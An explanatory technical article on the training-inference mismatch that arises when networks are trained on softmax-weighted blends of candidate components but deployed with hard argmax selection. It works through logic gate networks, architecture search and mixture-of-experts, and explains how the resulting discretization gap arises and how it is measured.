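# Training with soft mixtures and deploying with hard selection: the training-inference mismatch

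## What is the mismatch between soft training and hard selection?

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error with a loss function, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In some networks, training must also select one component from several candidates, such as two kinds of image filter, the logic gates AND and OR, or a hundred expert subnetworks. Small adjustments cannot settle an either-or choice directly, so designers often train the network on a weighted blend of all the candidates and, when training ends, keep only the one with the largest share of the blend. The finished network then performs a computation it never performed in training. Researchers call this a training-inference mismatch, where "inference" means running a trained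 network.

The pattern appears in several branches of machine learning, each with its own vocabulary. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, describes these cases in one notation. A single node is enough to show how the pattern works.

### A single selection node

A selection node is a place in a network where one component out of K has to do the work. For a given input, component i produces an output g_i. Each component also has a score, its logit z_i, and training adjusts the logits along with everything else. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

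w_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The designer sets the temperature τ. As τ approaches 0, almost all the weight goes to the component with the highest logit, and as τ grows, each weight approaches 1/K.

The soft mixture is the weighted sum of all K outputs:

h = Σ_i w_i g_i

Hard selection uses only the output of the component with the highest logit, i* = argmax_i z_i. Dividing all the logits by the same temperature τ doesn't change their order, so τ affects the soft mixture but not hard selection.

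Suppose a node has three candidate logic gates, AND, OR and XOR (XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), with logits 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1. The exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For inputs 1 and 0, AND outputs 0 while OR and XOR output 1, so the blend is 0.665 · 0 + 0.245 · 1 + 0.090 · 1 = 0.335. Hard selection picks AND, so the output is 0.

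The size of the disagreement depends on the input. For the input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the soft node computes 0, 0.335, 0.335 and 0.910, while the hard node, which uses only AND, computes 0, 0, 0 and 1. The two agree only at (0, 0), where all three gates output 0. Later layers adapted to the soft values during training but receive the hard ones in deployment.

### Why designers train with the blend

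Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every number it adjusts, and hard selection has no useful derivative. If the logit of OR rises from 1 to 1.5 and AND still has the larger logit, the output does not change. The derivative is therefore 0, and gradient descent cannot correct the logits, however large the error. When the two logits are equal, the output jumps and the derivative does not exist. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) state the general rule in *The Concrete Distribution*, which is that the derivative of argmax is 0 everywhere except where the selected option changes, and is undefined there.

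The soft mixture, by contrast, varies smoothly with every logit. Write δ = ∂L/∂h for the gradient arriving at the node's output, that is, the rate at which the loss L changes as the output changes. Raising z_j increases the weight of component j and shrinks all the others:

∂w_i/∂z_j = (w_i/τ) (1[i = j] − w_j)

The symbol 1[i = j] stands for 1 when i and j are the same component and for 0 otherwise. Multiplying each of these derivatives by g_i, adding them up and applying the chain rule gives the gradient for a logit:

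∂L/∂z_j = (δ/τ) · w_j · (g_j − h)

The term in brackets compares component j's output with the current blend. If a higher output would lower the loss, components with outputs above the blend gain weight and those below it lose weight. The factor w_j scales this correction by the component's current weight, so a component with almost no weight barely changes.

In the example, the gradients are 0.665 · (0 − 0.335) δ = −0.223δ for AND, 0.245 · (1 − 0.335) δ = 0.163δ for OR and 0.090 · (1 − 0.335) δ = 0.060δ for XOR. They sum to zero, as they do for any softmax, so under plain gradient descent one logit can rise only if another falls. Kim describes this as competition between the components. If δ is −1, the loss falls as the output rises, and one gradient step of size 1 moves the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.777, 1.163, 0.060). The blend rises from 0.335 to 0.419, but the hard output is still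 0 because AND still has the highest logit.

Some methods train with hard selection. Score-function estimators draw components at random and raise the probability of draws that gave good results. Their gradients are correct on average, but Maddison and colleagues note that they can have high variance. The straight-through estimator selects hard in the forward pass and takes its gradient from the soft mixture. Kim lists the concerns that have kept designers from training with hard selection: only the selected component influences learning directly, an early bad choice may become permanent, selections can flip abruptly, and convergence is typically slower.

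A blended network is an ordinary differentiable network, and Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, count such relaxations among the most stable methods to train. Each pass also gives information about every candidate, including those with little weight. Blending greatly reduced the computation needed for architecture search, in which an algorithm picks a network's operations. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, used gradient descent on a blend to find an image classifier in a few GPU days (days of work for one graphics processor). The classifier was competitive with those from two earlier searches, one by reinforcement learning that took 2,000 GPU days and one by evolution that took 3,150.

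### Why they deploy a single component

A blend has to run all K components every time the network is used. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the waste with networks made of two-input logic gates. During training, each neuron evaluates all 16 possible gates in floating-point arithmetic and stores 16 adjustable numbers. Each deployed neuron is a single gate, which can be recorded in 4 bits. A processor can apply that gate to 64 images at once with one operation on a 64-bit integer. The deployed networks classify more than a million images a second on one processor core, with over 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

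Sometimes the hardware requires hard selection. A circuit of Boolean gates carries only zeros and ones, so it cannot represent 0.335. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) considers logic gate networks particularly attractive where computing resources are scarce, because they replace floating-point arithmetic with simple logical operations. Niculae and colleagues point out more generally that some applications strictly need a discrete choice, however convenient the relaxation was in training.

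The remaining reason is readability. An engineer can check that a neuron is an AND gate, but a neuron that is 66.5% AND, 24.5% OR and 9% XOR is much harder to reason about. Petersen and colleagues cite earlier work that recommended small logic networks for clinical decisions because people can verify and interpret them. But Kim's own test networks are too large for a person to read gate by gate, with at least 64,000 gates in each of four to six layers.

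### Choices made once and choices made for every input

In architecture search and logic gate networks, the logits do not depend on the input. Hard selection therefore happens once, at the end of training, and the designer can delete the losing components. In DARTS, Liu and colleagues keep the two strongest operations leading into each node for image networks. They then discard the weights from the search and train the selected architecture from scratch. Retraining lets the surviving operations adapt to working without the blend, but it cannot repair a bad selection, so the remaining risk is that the blend gave the most weight to the wrong operations.

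Other networks compute the choice anew for each input. A small gating network, or router, reads the input x and produces the logits z_i(x). If one input gets the logits (2, 1, 0) and the next gets (0, 1, 2), the first component has the largest logit for one input and the third has the largest for the other. Mixture-of-experts models are the best-known example. Their components, called experts, are subnetworks, and in a language model the router assigns experts to every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) explain in *Switch Transformers* that this design is appealing because the number of weights can grow while the computation for each token stays constant.

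A model with a router must keep all its experts, because the next input may need any of them, so hard selection reduces computing time but not storage. The router's weights also change with the input, which adds another reason for the disagreement between soft and hard to vary from input to input. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) compares two versions of such a model with the same experts and router, one that blends the experts and one that uses only the top expert. The two versions differ appreciably only on inputs where the two highest logits are close.

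### Which designs have the mismatch

Hard selection at inference causes a mismatch only if training used a different rule, and many designs use the same rule in both phases. For example, the Switch Transformer of Fedus and colleagues sends each token to the single expert with the highest router score during both training and inference. It also multiplies the expert's output by that expert's softmax weight, which lets a gradient reach the router even though only one expert runs. The model applies this weight in both phases, so it introduces no mismatch.

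A second example, from data compression, is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). It encodes images or sound as entries from a learned codebook of vectors. In every forward pass, it replaces each encoded vector with the nearest codebook entry, so the distance to an entry serves as the logit. They had also tried to train from scratch on a relaxation that hardens over time, but failed. The decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs the original, could always recover what it needed from the continuous blend, so the model never really selected entries.

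A model can also keep its soft mixture when it is deployed. The original mixture of experts, from 1991, blended its experts in both training and use. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) introduces Soft MoE, which blends the inputs as well as the outputs. Each expert receives weighted averages of all the input tokens, and each output token is a weighted average of the experts' results. Kim describes the drawback of this design as activating all experts. It does activate them all, but this adds less computation than it might seem, because the amount depends on the number of averages and hardly at all on the number of experts. One of the image models, with 128 experts in 16 of its layers, had over 40 times as many weights as its conventional counterpart and took 2% longer to run. The need to limit computation therefore does not always force a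 designer into hard selection, but a Boolean circuit still requires it because it cannot carry an average.

Following Kim, the table sorts the designs by what they do in each phase. Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest router scores.

| Pattern | Design | Components | In training | At inference | Mismatch by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, then hard | Logic gate networks | Logic gates | Soft mixture | Highest logit | Yes |
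| Soft, then hard | DARTS | Operations | Soft mixture | Highest logits | Yes |
| Hard throughout | Switch Transformer and other sparse mixtures of experts | Expert subnetworks | Top-k routing | Top-k routing | No |
| Hard throughout | VQ-VAE | Codebook entries | Nearest entry | Nearest entry | No |
| Soft throughout | Original mixture of experts | Expert subnetworks | Soft mixture | Soft mixture | No |
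| Soft throughout | Soft MoE | Expert subnetworks | Weighted averages of tokens and outputs | Same as in training | No |

Only the designs that are soft in training and hard at inference have the mismatch by construction. The models with random discrete variables that Maddison and colleagues train belong in this group, since they too are trained as relaxed networks and evaluated as discrete ones. Kim's table also includes architecture search methods such as GDAS, which don't fit neatly into any of the patterns. They draw a component at random during training and take the highest-scoring one at the end. Kim rates the resulting gap as small.

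The term "training-inference mismatch" also refers to a different problem in the reinforcement learning of language models. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients load identical weights but assign different probabilities to the same token, because their numerical implementations differ. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this disagreement is generally greater in mixture-of-experts models, but it arises without any switch from a blend to a single component.

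The mismatch is built into the computation, but it doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. If one weight at each node is close to 1 by the end of training, the blend is nearly the same as the selected component. Researchers therefore measure the effect on performance separately, as the discretization gap, which is the change in accuracy or loss when a trained soft model switches to hard selection with its weights unchanged. Gerlach points out that the gap can be positive or negative, so a network may do better after the switch.

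## Why does accuracy fall when a blend is replaced by one component?

Switching to hard selection lowers accuracy only if the resulting changes at individual nodes alter which class has the highest score. The change at a single node has an exact formula.

### The gap at one node

Because the weights sum to 1, the hard output g_{i*} equals Σ_i w_i g_{i*}. Subtracting this from the soft output h = Σ_i w_i g_i gives

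h − g_{i*} = Σ_{i≠i*} w_i (g_i − g_{i*})

Kim calls this difference the selection gap. Each unselected component adds its weight times its output minus the selected component's output, so the gap is the sum of these terms. In the earlier example, AND, OR and XOR have the logits 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1. For the input (1, 0), the gap is 0.245 · (1 − 0) + 0.090 · (1 − 0) = 0.335. For (1, 1), OR and AND have the same output, so only XOR contributes, and the gap is 0.090 · (0 − 1) = −0.090.

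Kim also gives an upper limit. If Δmax is the largest difference |g_i − g_{i*}| between any component and the winner, then

|h − g_{i*}| ≤ (1 − w_{i*}) Δmax

The factor 1 − w_{i*} is the total weight of the discarded components. The gap reaches the limit when all of that weight belongs to components that differ from the selected one by the full Δmax in the same direction. For (1, 0), OR and XOR both exceed AND by 1, so the gap equals the limit, 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. For (1, 1), the limit is still 0.335, but the gap's magnitude is only 0.090.

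Losing components can also cancel each other. If the winner outputs 0.5 and two others with equal weights output 0 and 1, the gap is zero. Boolean gates with binary inputs cannot cancel in this way, because every gate that disagrees with the winner outputs the opposite bit. Their gap is therefore the total weight of the gates that disagree.

In networks that choose between larger operations, such as image filters, Δmax can be far above 1. Discarding an operation with a weight of 0.05 shifts the output by 1 if its output is 20 higher than the selected operation's. He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *DiNTS*, a search method for networks that segment 3D medical images, warn that even a small weight on a discarded operation can matter to later layers. They add that rules about the network's shape can require removing components with large weights. If the final network may contain only one path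 from input to output, every connection off that path must be removed, whatever its weight.

The component with the highest weight is not always the one closest to the blend. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a neuron with inputs A and B that puts a weight of 0.4 on the gate that passes on A, 0.3 on the gate that passes on B, and 0.3 on OR. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the blend is 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. Hard selection picks A, whose squared differences from the blend add up to 0.45, compared with 0.25 for OR. For the input (0, 1), B and OR both output 1 and together hold more weight than A, but hard selection compares each of them with A separately.

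### How temperature changes the gap

The table shows the example node at three temperatures, which change only the blend.

| τ | Weight on AND | Weight on OR | Weight on XOR | Blend for (1, 0) | Hard output for (1, 0) | Blend for (1, 1) | Hard output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.910 | 1 |
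| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0 | 0.814 | 1 |

The blend for (1, 0) passes 0.5 at about τ = 2.08. Above that value, the blend is closer to 1 than to 0, but AND still has the highest logit, so the hard output is still 0.

What matters is the winner's lead over the runner-up, measured in units of the temperature. A lemma in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), a work on training models whose predictions feed an optimization problem, makes this precise. If m is the difference between the two highest logits, the lemma implies

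1 − w_{i*} ≤ (K − 1) e^{−m/τ}

Halving the temperature therefore tightens this limit as much as doubling the lead does. With 16 candidate gates, a lead of 7.3τ keeps the total weight of the losing gates below 0.01.

Training at a very low temperature could make the gap negligible, but it would also shrink the gradients. At τ = 0.1, the blend for (1, 0) is 0.00005. The gradient for AND's logit is then about 500 times smaller than at τ = 1, so the node hardly learns from an error on this input. Kim describes this as a dilemma for soft mixtures, since concentrating the weight on one component closes the gap but also removes the learning signal.

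### Hedging

The gap would also vanish if training always drove one weight towards 1, but often it does not, because a blend can have a lower loss than any of its components. Kim calls this hedging. A blend can take any value in the convex hull of the component outputs, which for two numbers is the interval between them, while hard selection can produce only the outputs themselves.

Suppose a node should output 0.5 and has two components, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. With equal weights, the blend outputs 0.5 and has a squared error of 0, while either component alone has a squared error of 0.25. Once the weights are equal, the gradient reaching the node is zero, so the weights stay equal however long training continues. Such in-between targets can easily arise inside a network, for instance when a later layer adds up many outputs and a value of 0.5 contributes half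 as much as a value of 1.

For squared error, the advantage of blending has an exact size. If t is the target, then

(h − t)² = Σ_i w_i (g_i − t)² − Σ_i w_i (g_i − h)²

The first sum is the components' average error when each is used alone, and the second measures how widely their outputs spread around the blend. In the example both are 0.25. The blend's error is never higher than the components' average error, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. The blend may not beat the best component, and it cannot if that component hits the target exactly.

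Maddison and colleagues note that a choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits (2 bits for four options), while a precise set of weights can carry much more. Training may therefore settle on intermediate weights, and the discrete network then has what they call a large "integrality gap". In optimization, this term means the difference between the best relaxed solution and the best whole-number one. The soft version of the VQ-VAE failed in a similar way.

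Maddison and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 240 random two-valued units to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. They tried a range of temperatures and compared the relaxed network's loss with the discrete network's. At high temperatures, the units passed on values between the two permitted ones, and the discrete network did worse than the relaxed one. Their theory guarantees that the random weights for n options will not cluster around an intermediate value if the temperature is at most 1/(n − 1). They call this guideline conservative, and the best temperatures in their experiments were well above it, at 1 for four options and 2/3 for eight.

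Soft training does not always lead to hedging. Kim trained six-layer networks at τ = 1 on MNIST images reduced to black and white, and counted the gates whose top weight exceeded 0.9. With a plain soft mixture, 75% to 96% of the gates did, depending on the layer. When Kim added Gumbel noise (random numbers added to the soft mixture's logits in every pass), only 45% to 66% did. In these networks, competition between the gates was usually enough to produce commitment, and Kim concludes that the noise contributed more to hedging than the blending did.

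### From one node to the whole network

Later layers have adapted to blended inputs, so replacing the blend at one node with a single component also disturbs the nodes after it. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) argues that in architecture search the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer.

The growth is easy to calculate for logic gates. For inputs between 0 and 1, the continuous version of AND is a · b and that of OR is a + b − a · b. Suppose two copies of the example node, both with output 0.335, feed an OR gate that has already committed completely. Its output is 0.335 + 0.335 − 0.112 = 0.558. After the switch to hard selection, both inputs are 0, so its output is 0. Feeding two such OR gates into a third raises the soft value to about 0.80, while the hard value stays 0. The gap between soft and hard outputs has grown from 0.335 to 0.80, even though neither later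 layer blends anything. With AND gates instead, it would have shrunk to 0.112 and then to 0.013. A two-input gate can at most add the shifts in its inputs, so the largest shift can at most double in each such layer.

Kim gives a bound on the resulting change in loss for networks that add up gate outputs. Logic gate networks commonly divide their last layer into one group of gates per class and use each group's sum as the score for that class, so the selection gaps within a group add up too. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, responds to a change in the score of class c at the rate σ_c − 1[c = y], where σ_c is the hard network's predicted probability for class c and y is the correct class. The sizes of these rates add up to 2(1 − σ_y), which leads to

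|ΔL| ≤ 2(1 − σ_y) · max_c Σ_{n in c} (1 − w_{n,i*}) + O(‖Δ‖²)

Here n runs over the gates in the group for class c, and Δ is the list of changes in the class scores. The bound is small if the hard network already gives the right class a high probability or if the gates have each put essentially all their weight on one component. But it can be large even when every gate is close to that point, because the contributions add up across gates. With 1,000 gates per class, a top weight of 0.99 at each and σ_y = 0.9, the main term is 2 · 0.1 · 10 = 2, while the hard network's own loss is only about 0.1. Kim's networks reduce the effect by dividing the sums by a constant, which is about 39 for a group of 6,400 gates.

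The main term is limited in deep networks because it counts only the weights of the gates in the last layer and treats their inputs as fixed. In the OR example, the final gate already puts all its weight on one choice and would add nothing to the sum, yet its output changes by 0.80. The formula therefore fits a network with a single layer of choices, or one where each gate in the earlier layers already puts all its weight on one choice.

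In other cases the bound is too pessimistic, and Kim notes that node gaps can partly cancel. If 1,000 gates are each off by 0.1 with random signs, their sum is typically off by about 3, compared with 100 if all the signs agree. Adding the same amount to every class score changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. An unequal shift changes the prediction only if another class's score overtakes the predicted class's, so the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same.

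Gerlach constructs a network in which the errors from hard selection do not cancel. Each of its N gates blends a constant 0 and a constant 1, with a weight of 10/N on the 1, and the prediction depends on the sum of the gates' outputs. With 1,000 gates, each outputs 0.01 and the sum is 10. Hard selection sets every gate to 0, so the sum falls to 0. With a million gates, each puts 99.999% of its weight on 0, but the sum still drops from 10 to 0. Making each gate's gap smaller does not help if the number of gates grows at the same rate.

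Experiments with deeper networks are consistent with this accumulation. In Kim's soft-mixture networks on black-and-white MNIST at τ = 2, the largest gap after the early phase of training was 0.3 percentage points with four layers, 1.6 with five and 24 with six. By the end of training, even the six-layer gap had fallen to 0.6 points. At τ = 1, the peak was at most 0.2 points at all three depths. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) also reports larger gaps in deeper logic gate networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and these gaps took longer to shrink. Depth may let errors build up over more layers, but it may also slow training and so delay commitment, and these comparisons cannot separate the two effects.

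### The curvature account

Another explanation, suggested in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019), is that the drop in accuracy depends on the shape of the loss around the soft solution. The selection weights of all the nodes together form a point, which training brings to the soft solution. Hard selection then moves this point to a corner, where each node has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0. If the loss is flat around the soft solution, it should be similar at the corner, but if it curves sharply, it may be much higher there. The paper's measurements support part of this explanation, since low curvature never went with a large drop in accuracy.

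Chen and Hsieh (2020), in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, put the argument into a formula:

L(A_hard) = L(A_soft) + ½ (A_hard − A_soft)ᵀ H̄ (A_hard − A_soft)

The matrix H̄ is an average of the Hessian (the second derivatives of the loss) along the line from the soft point to the hard one. The formula has no first-order term because Chen and Hsieh assume that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. This also explains why the loss usually rises after the switch, since the loss rises or stays level in every direction from a minimum.

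Hedging determines how far the weights have to move when one component replaces the blend, and curvature determines how much the loss rises over that distance. In the node with target 0.5, the loss is (w − 0.5)², where w is the weight on the component that outputs 1. The second derivative is 2 and the switch moves w by 0.5, so the formula gives ½ · 2 · 0.5² = 0.25, exactly the error of a single component. In the node with AND, OR and XOR, the squared distance from the soft weights to the hard ones rises from 0.03 at τ = 0.5 to 0.18 at τ = 1 and 0.37 at τ = 2.

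The formula holds for a move of any size if it uses the average Hessian, but calculating that average requires knowing the loss along the whole path to the corner. To make a prediction from the soft solution alone, Chen and Hsieh assume that the Hessian stays roughly constant nearby. The rise in loss is then at most about ‖H‖ · ‖A_hard − A_soft‖², where H is the Hessian at the soft solution. They warn that this bound may be quite loose, because it keeps the network's other weights fixed, whereas architecture search normally retrains them. In their plot of a DARTS network, a small change in the selection weights took accuracy from over 90% to under 10%. This also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant Hessian, because curvature measured only at the starting point is a poor guide to such a steep drop.

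The distance to the corner also depends on the coordinates. It is finite in selection weights but infinite in logits, because a softmax gives a component a weight of exactly 1 only when its logit exceeds all the others by an infinite amount. Zela and colleagues measured curvature with respect to the logits, so multiplying their results by a distance does not predict the loss.

Yousefi and colleagues apply the curvature account to logic gate networks and argue that Gumbel noise flattens the loss. Kim disputes this, and also objects that they treat the loss as a direct function of the softmax weights, when in a deep network the effect of a choice passes through several more layers before reaching the loss.

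Gerlach tested how far from the soft solution such local approximations stay accurate in convolutional logic gate networks. Gerlach fixed one neuron to each of its 16 candidate gates in turn, left the rest of the network soft, and compared the actual change in loss with a prediction from derivatives at the soft solution. The prediction error grew with the distance the neuron's output moved, with a median rank correlation of 0.88 for first-order predictions and 0.80 for second-order ones. Including curvature made the typical error much smaller, but the change in loss from large moves remained hard to predict.

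Most switches to the top-scoring gate changed the output very little, with a median squared change of 0.0000029. For these switches, the first-order term alone predicted well whether the loss would rise or fall. That term would be zero if the gradient were zero, so these networks, which Gerlach examined at several points during training, did not exactly meet Chen and Hsieh's assumption. The test also switched only one gate at a time, whereas deployment switches all of them together, and the combined change can be large even when each individual change is small.

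## How is the gap measured?

To measure the discretization gap, an experimenter runs the same trained network on the same data with soft mixtures and then with hard selection, and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is usually soft minus hard for accuracy and hard minus soft for loss, so a positive gap means the network performs worse with hard selection. If a network classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly with soft mixtures and 9,780 with hard selection, the gap is 0.2 percentage points.

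Subtracting one accuracy from the other hides how many images changed between right and wrong. If switching to hard selection changes 60 of the 10,000 test images from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the gap is 0.2 points, although 100 results changed. The standard error of the gap is about √100/10,000, or 0.1 points, so a gap of 0.1 points is hard to distinguish from zero with a test set of this size.

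### Choices that change the number

To measure the gap, the soft and hard networks must be tested on the same images. Yousefi and colleagues trained six-layer logic gate networks on eight image datasets. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the soft network scored 52.04% and the hard network scored 50.72%, so switching to hard selection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The soft network classified all the training images correctly, and comparing that result with the hard network's test score would give a difference of 49 points, nearly all of it the ordinary drop from training images to new ones.

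On the CIFAR-10 training images the gap was zero, because both versions got every image right. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gap was larger on training images (3.05 points) than on test images (0.76 points). The smaller test gap is a little misleading, because the soft network got only 23.86% of the test images right. Switching to hard selection reduced its correct answers by 3.2%, compared with 2.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images.

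Yousefi and colleagues report the absolute difference between the two accuracies, which doesn't show whether the hard network did better or worse. Kim keeps the sign, which in some cases reverses the meaning of the result. In one group of Kim's networks, each node used a randomly drawn gate in every training pass. At a temperature of 0.05, training failed. With the random draws switched on, the networks classified about 10% of the digits correctly, no better than guessing, while the same networks with fixed hard selection reached about 50%. The signed gap is −40 points, but the absolute difference would make this gain look like a large loss. A report of the gap should also say whether the training noise was on when the first accuracy was measured.

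The loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, so it is more sensitive to small changes. But the loss depends on the constant that divides the class scores, so losses from networks with different constants are not directly comparable. Accuracy doesn't depend on this constant, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

The timing of the measurement can matter more than any of this. In Kim's six-layer soft-mixture networks trained on CIFAR-10 at τ = 2, the gap peaked at 9 points during training but was only 0.3 at the end. The gap on black-and-white MNIST was also much larger during training than at the end. The final figure matters to someone deploying a finished network, and the peak matters to anyone who might have to stop training early. Small peaks are weak evidence of a gap, however, because Kim reported the highest of about 80 readings, taken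 every 500 steps over the last 80% of training. The highest of that many noisy readings will usually be above zero even if the true gap is zero throughout.

Finally, the weights have to stay the same before and after the switch. If the designer retrains the network after the switch, as Liu and colleagues do in DARTS, the measured gap also includes the effect of retraining. Retraining may repair most of the damage from the switch, or the new training run may be longer or better tuned than the old one.

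### Why logic gate networks make a clean test

Yousefi and colleagues point out that a logic gate network cannot recover from the switch as a searched architecture can, because logic gates have no weights to retrain. In the standard design the wiring is also fixed, so training changes only the logits, and comparing the network before and after the switch isolates the effect of the selection rule.

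Each neuron in such a network takes its inputs from two randomly chosen neurons in the previous layer. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include the constants 0 and 1 and gates that pass on one input unchanged. Petersen and colleagues made all 16 differentiable by replacing each with a formula that also accepts fractions, such as a · b for AND, a + b − 2ab for XOR, and 1 − a for NOT A. Each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 when its inputs are independent bits that equal 1 with probabilities a and b.

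Some designs learn the wiring as well. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) connect each gate input to a blend of several candidate wires. A neuron then has three selection nodes, one for its gate and one for each input, and the full gap includes the effect of switching all three to hard selection. They lower the temperature of the wire choice to 0.0001 by the end of training. They report that each blend has by then reduced to a single wire, so switching the wires to hard selection adds almost nothing to the gap.

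The same protocol works for quantities other than accuracy. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) train logic gate networks to take up less space on a chip. Their loss function includes the softmax-weighted average area of the 16 gates. In their cell library, AND and OR each take 9.52 square micrometres and XOR takes 15.24. The example node, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on AND, OR and XOR, therefore counts as 10.04 square micrometres during training, but the chip needs only 9.52 for its AND gate. For accuracy, they report one figure per network (98.04% on MNIST and 60.07% on CIFAR-10 without the area term), which is not enough to calculate a gap.

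### Separating selection from computation

Keeping one gate per neuron removes the blend, but the gate may still be a formula that works with fractions. If an input is a grey pixel with the value 0.6, a · b accepts it as it is, whereas a Boolean AND gate needs a 0 or a 1. Kim separates the two effects by measuring accuracy on the test set in three ways:

- A_mix uses the same computation as training, which for a soft mixture is the blend of continuous gates.
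- A_single uses only the gate with the highest logit, still in its continuous form.
- A_Boolean uses that gate in its exact Boolean form and treats inputs above 0.5 as 1 and all others as 0.

The total gap then splits into two parts:

A_mix − A_Boolean = (A_mix − A_single) + (A_single − A_Boolean)

The first bracket is the selection gap and the second is the computation gap. In the example node, inputs of 0.6 and 0.7 give a blend of 0.536. The continuous AND gives 0.42, and the Boolean AND gives 1 because both inputs are above 0.5. Selecting the continuous AND lowers the output by 0.116, and replacing it with the Boolean AND then raises the output by 0.58. The two gaps can have opposite signs, so a small total gap may be the sum of two larger ones.

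With binary inputs, A_single and A_Boolean are identical, so the computation gap is always zero. Each formula reproduces its gate's truth table exactly for zeros and ones. For example, a · b gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Every layer of selected gates therefore receives and outputs only zeros and ones. The blended network still passes fractions between layers, but these disappear when single gates replace the blends, so their effect is part of the selection gap.

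Kim uses this fact to isolate the effect of selection, reducing MNIST to black and white and converting each colour channel of CIFAR-10 into 31 bits, one for each brightness threshold. Any detail the thresholds discard is missing from both runs, so its loss may lower accuracy without affecting the gap.

For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kim calculates that the continuous and Boolean outputs differ by 0.25 on average for a gate that passes one input through and by 0.219 for AND and OR. Kim also lists 0.167 for XOR, but integrating the formula gives 0.375. Real images can be much closer to binary. In MNIST, 91.3% of pixel values are below 0.1 or above 0.9. Kim's networks trained with hard selection have no selection gap. On the original grey images, they ended with total gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 points, all from computation.

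The computation gap of a whole network can depend on how it was trained, although Kim describes the gap as the same for every training method. Kim's description is true of a given gate with given inputs, but different methods select different gates. Kim's counts show that networks trained with hard selection use XOR and its negation more often than networks trained with the other methods, and these gates are highly sensitive to rounding.

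### What softly trained networks lose

In most experiments, the gap at the end of soft training is small. The table shows test results for networks trained with plain soft mixtures.

| Data | Network | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Randomly wired | Below 0.1 | Petersen and colleagues |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 64,000 gates | 0.17 | Yousefi and colleagues |
| MNIST, black and white | 6 layers of 64,000 gates, τ = 1 | 0.0 | Kim |
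| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 6 layers of 64,000 gates | 0.36 | Yousefi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers of 64,000 gates | 1.31 | Yousefi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 31 thresholds per channel | 6 layers of 128,000 gates, τ = 1 | 0.0 | Kim |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers of 256,000 gates | About 3 | Yousefi and colleagues |

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small group of gates at every position in an image, also end training with little or no gap. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) plots soft and hard accuracy on CIFAR-10 throughout training, and the two are far apart early on but very close by the end. Petersen and colleagues explain that the network first learns a smooth solution in which many neurons still mix several gates, and that these neurons later converge to single gates.

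The two six-layer results on CIFAR-10 show that the training set-up can matter a lot. Kim's learning rate was five times the default that Yousefi and colleagues used, and a higher rate lets the logits move apart faster. Kim's networks were also twice as wide and received more finely graded inputs, so the comparison does not show which difference closed the gap.

Yousefi and colleagues measured the 3-point gap on a 12-layer network that was still improving when it reached their limit of 48 hours of GPU time per run. They found that the gap grows with depth by comparing networks of 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers with the same width.

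To find out which neurons had not converged to a single gate, Yousefi and colleagues calculated the entropy of each neuron's gate weights, −Σ w_i ln w_i. It is 0 if one gate has all the weight and ln 16 ≈ 2.77 if all 16 gates have equal weights. Neurons in these networks start with random logits and an entropy of about 2.27. The researchers sampled 100,000 untrained neurons and called a trained neuron "unused" if its entropy was above the sample's 2.5th percentile. By this definition, 49.81% of the neurons in the softly trained network were unused, many of them in the early layers.

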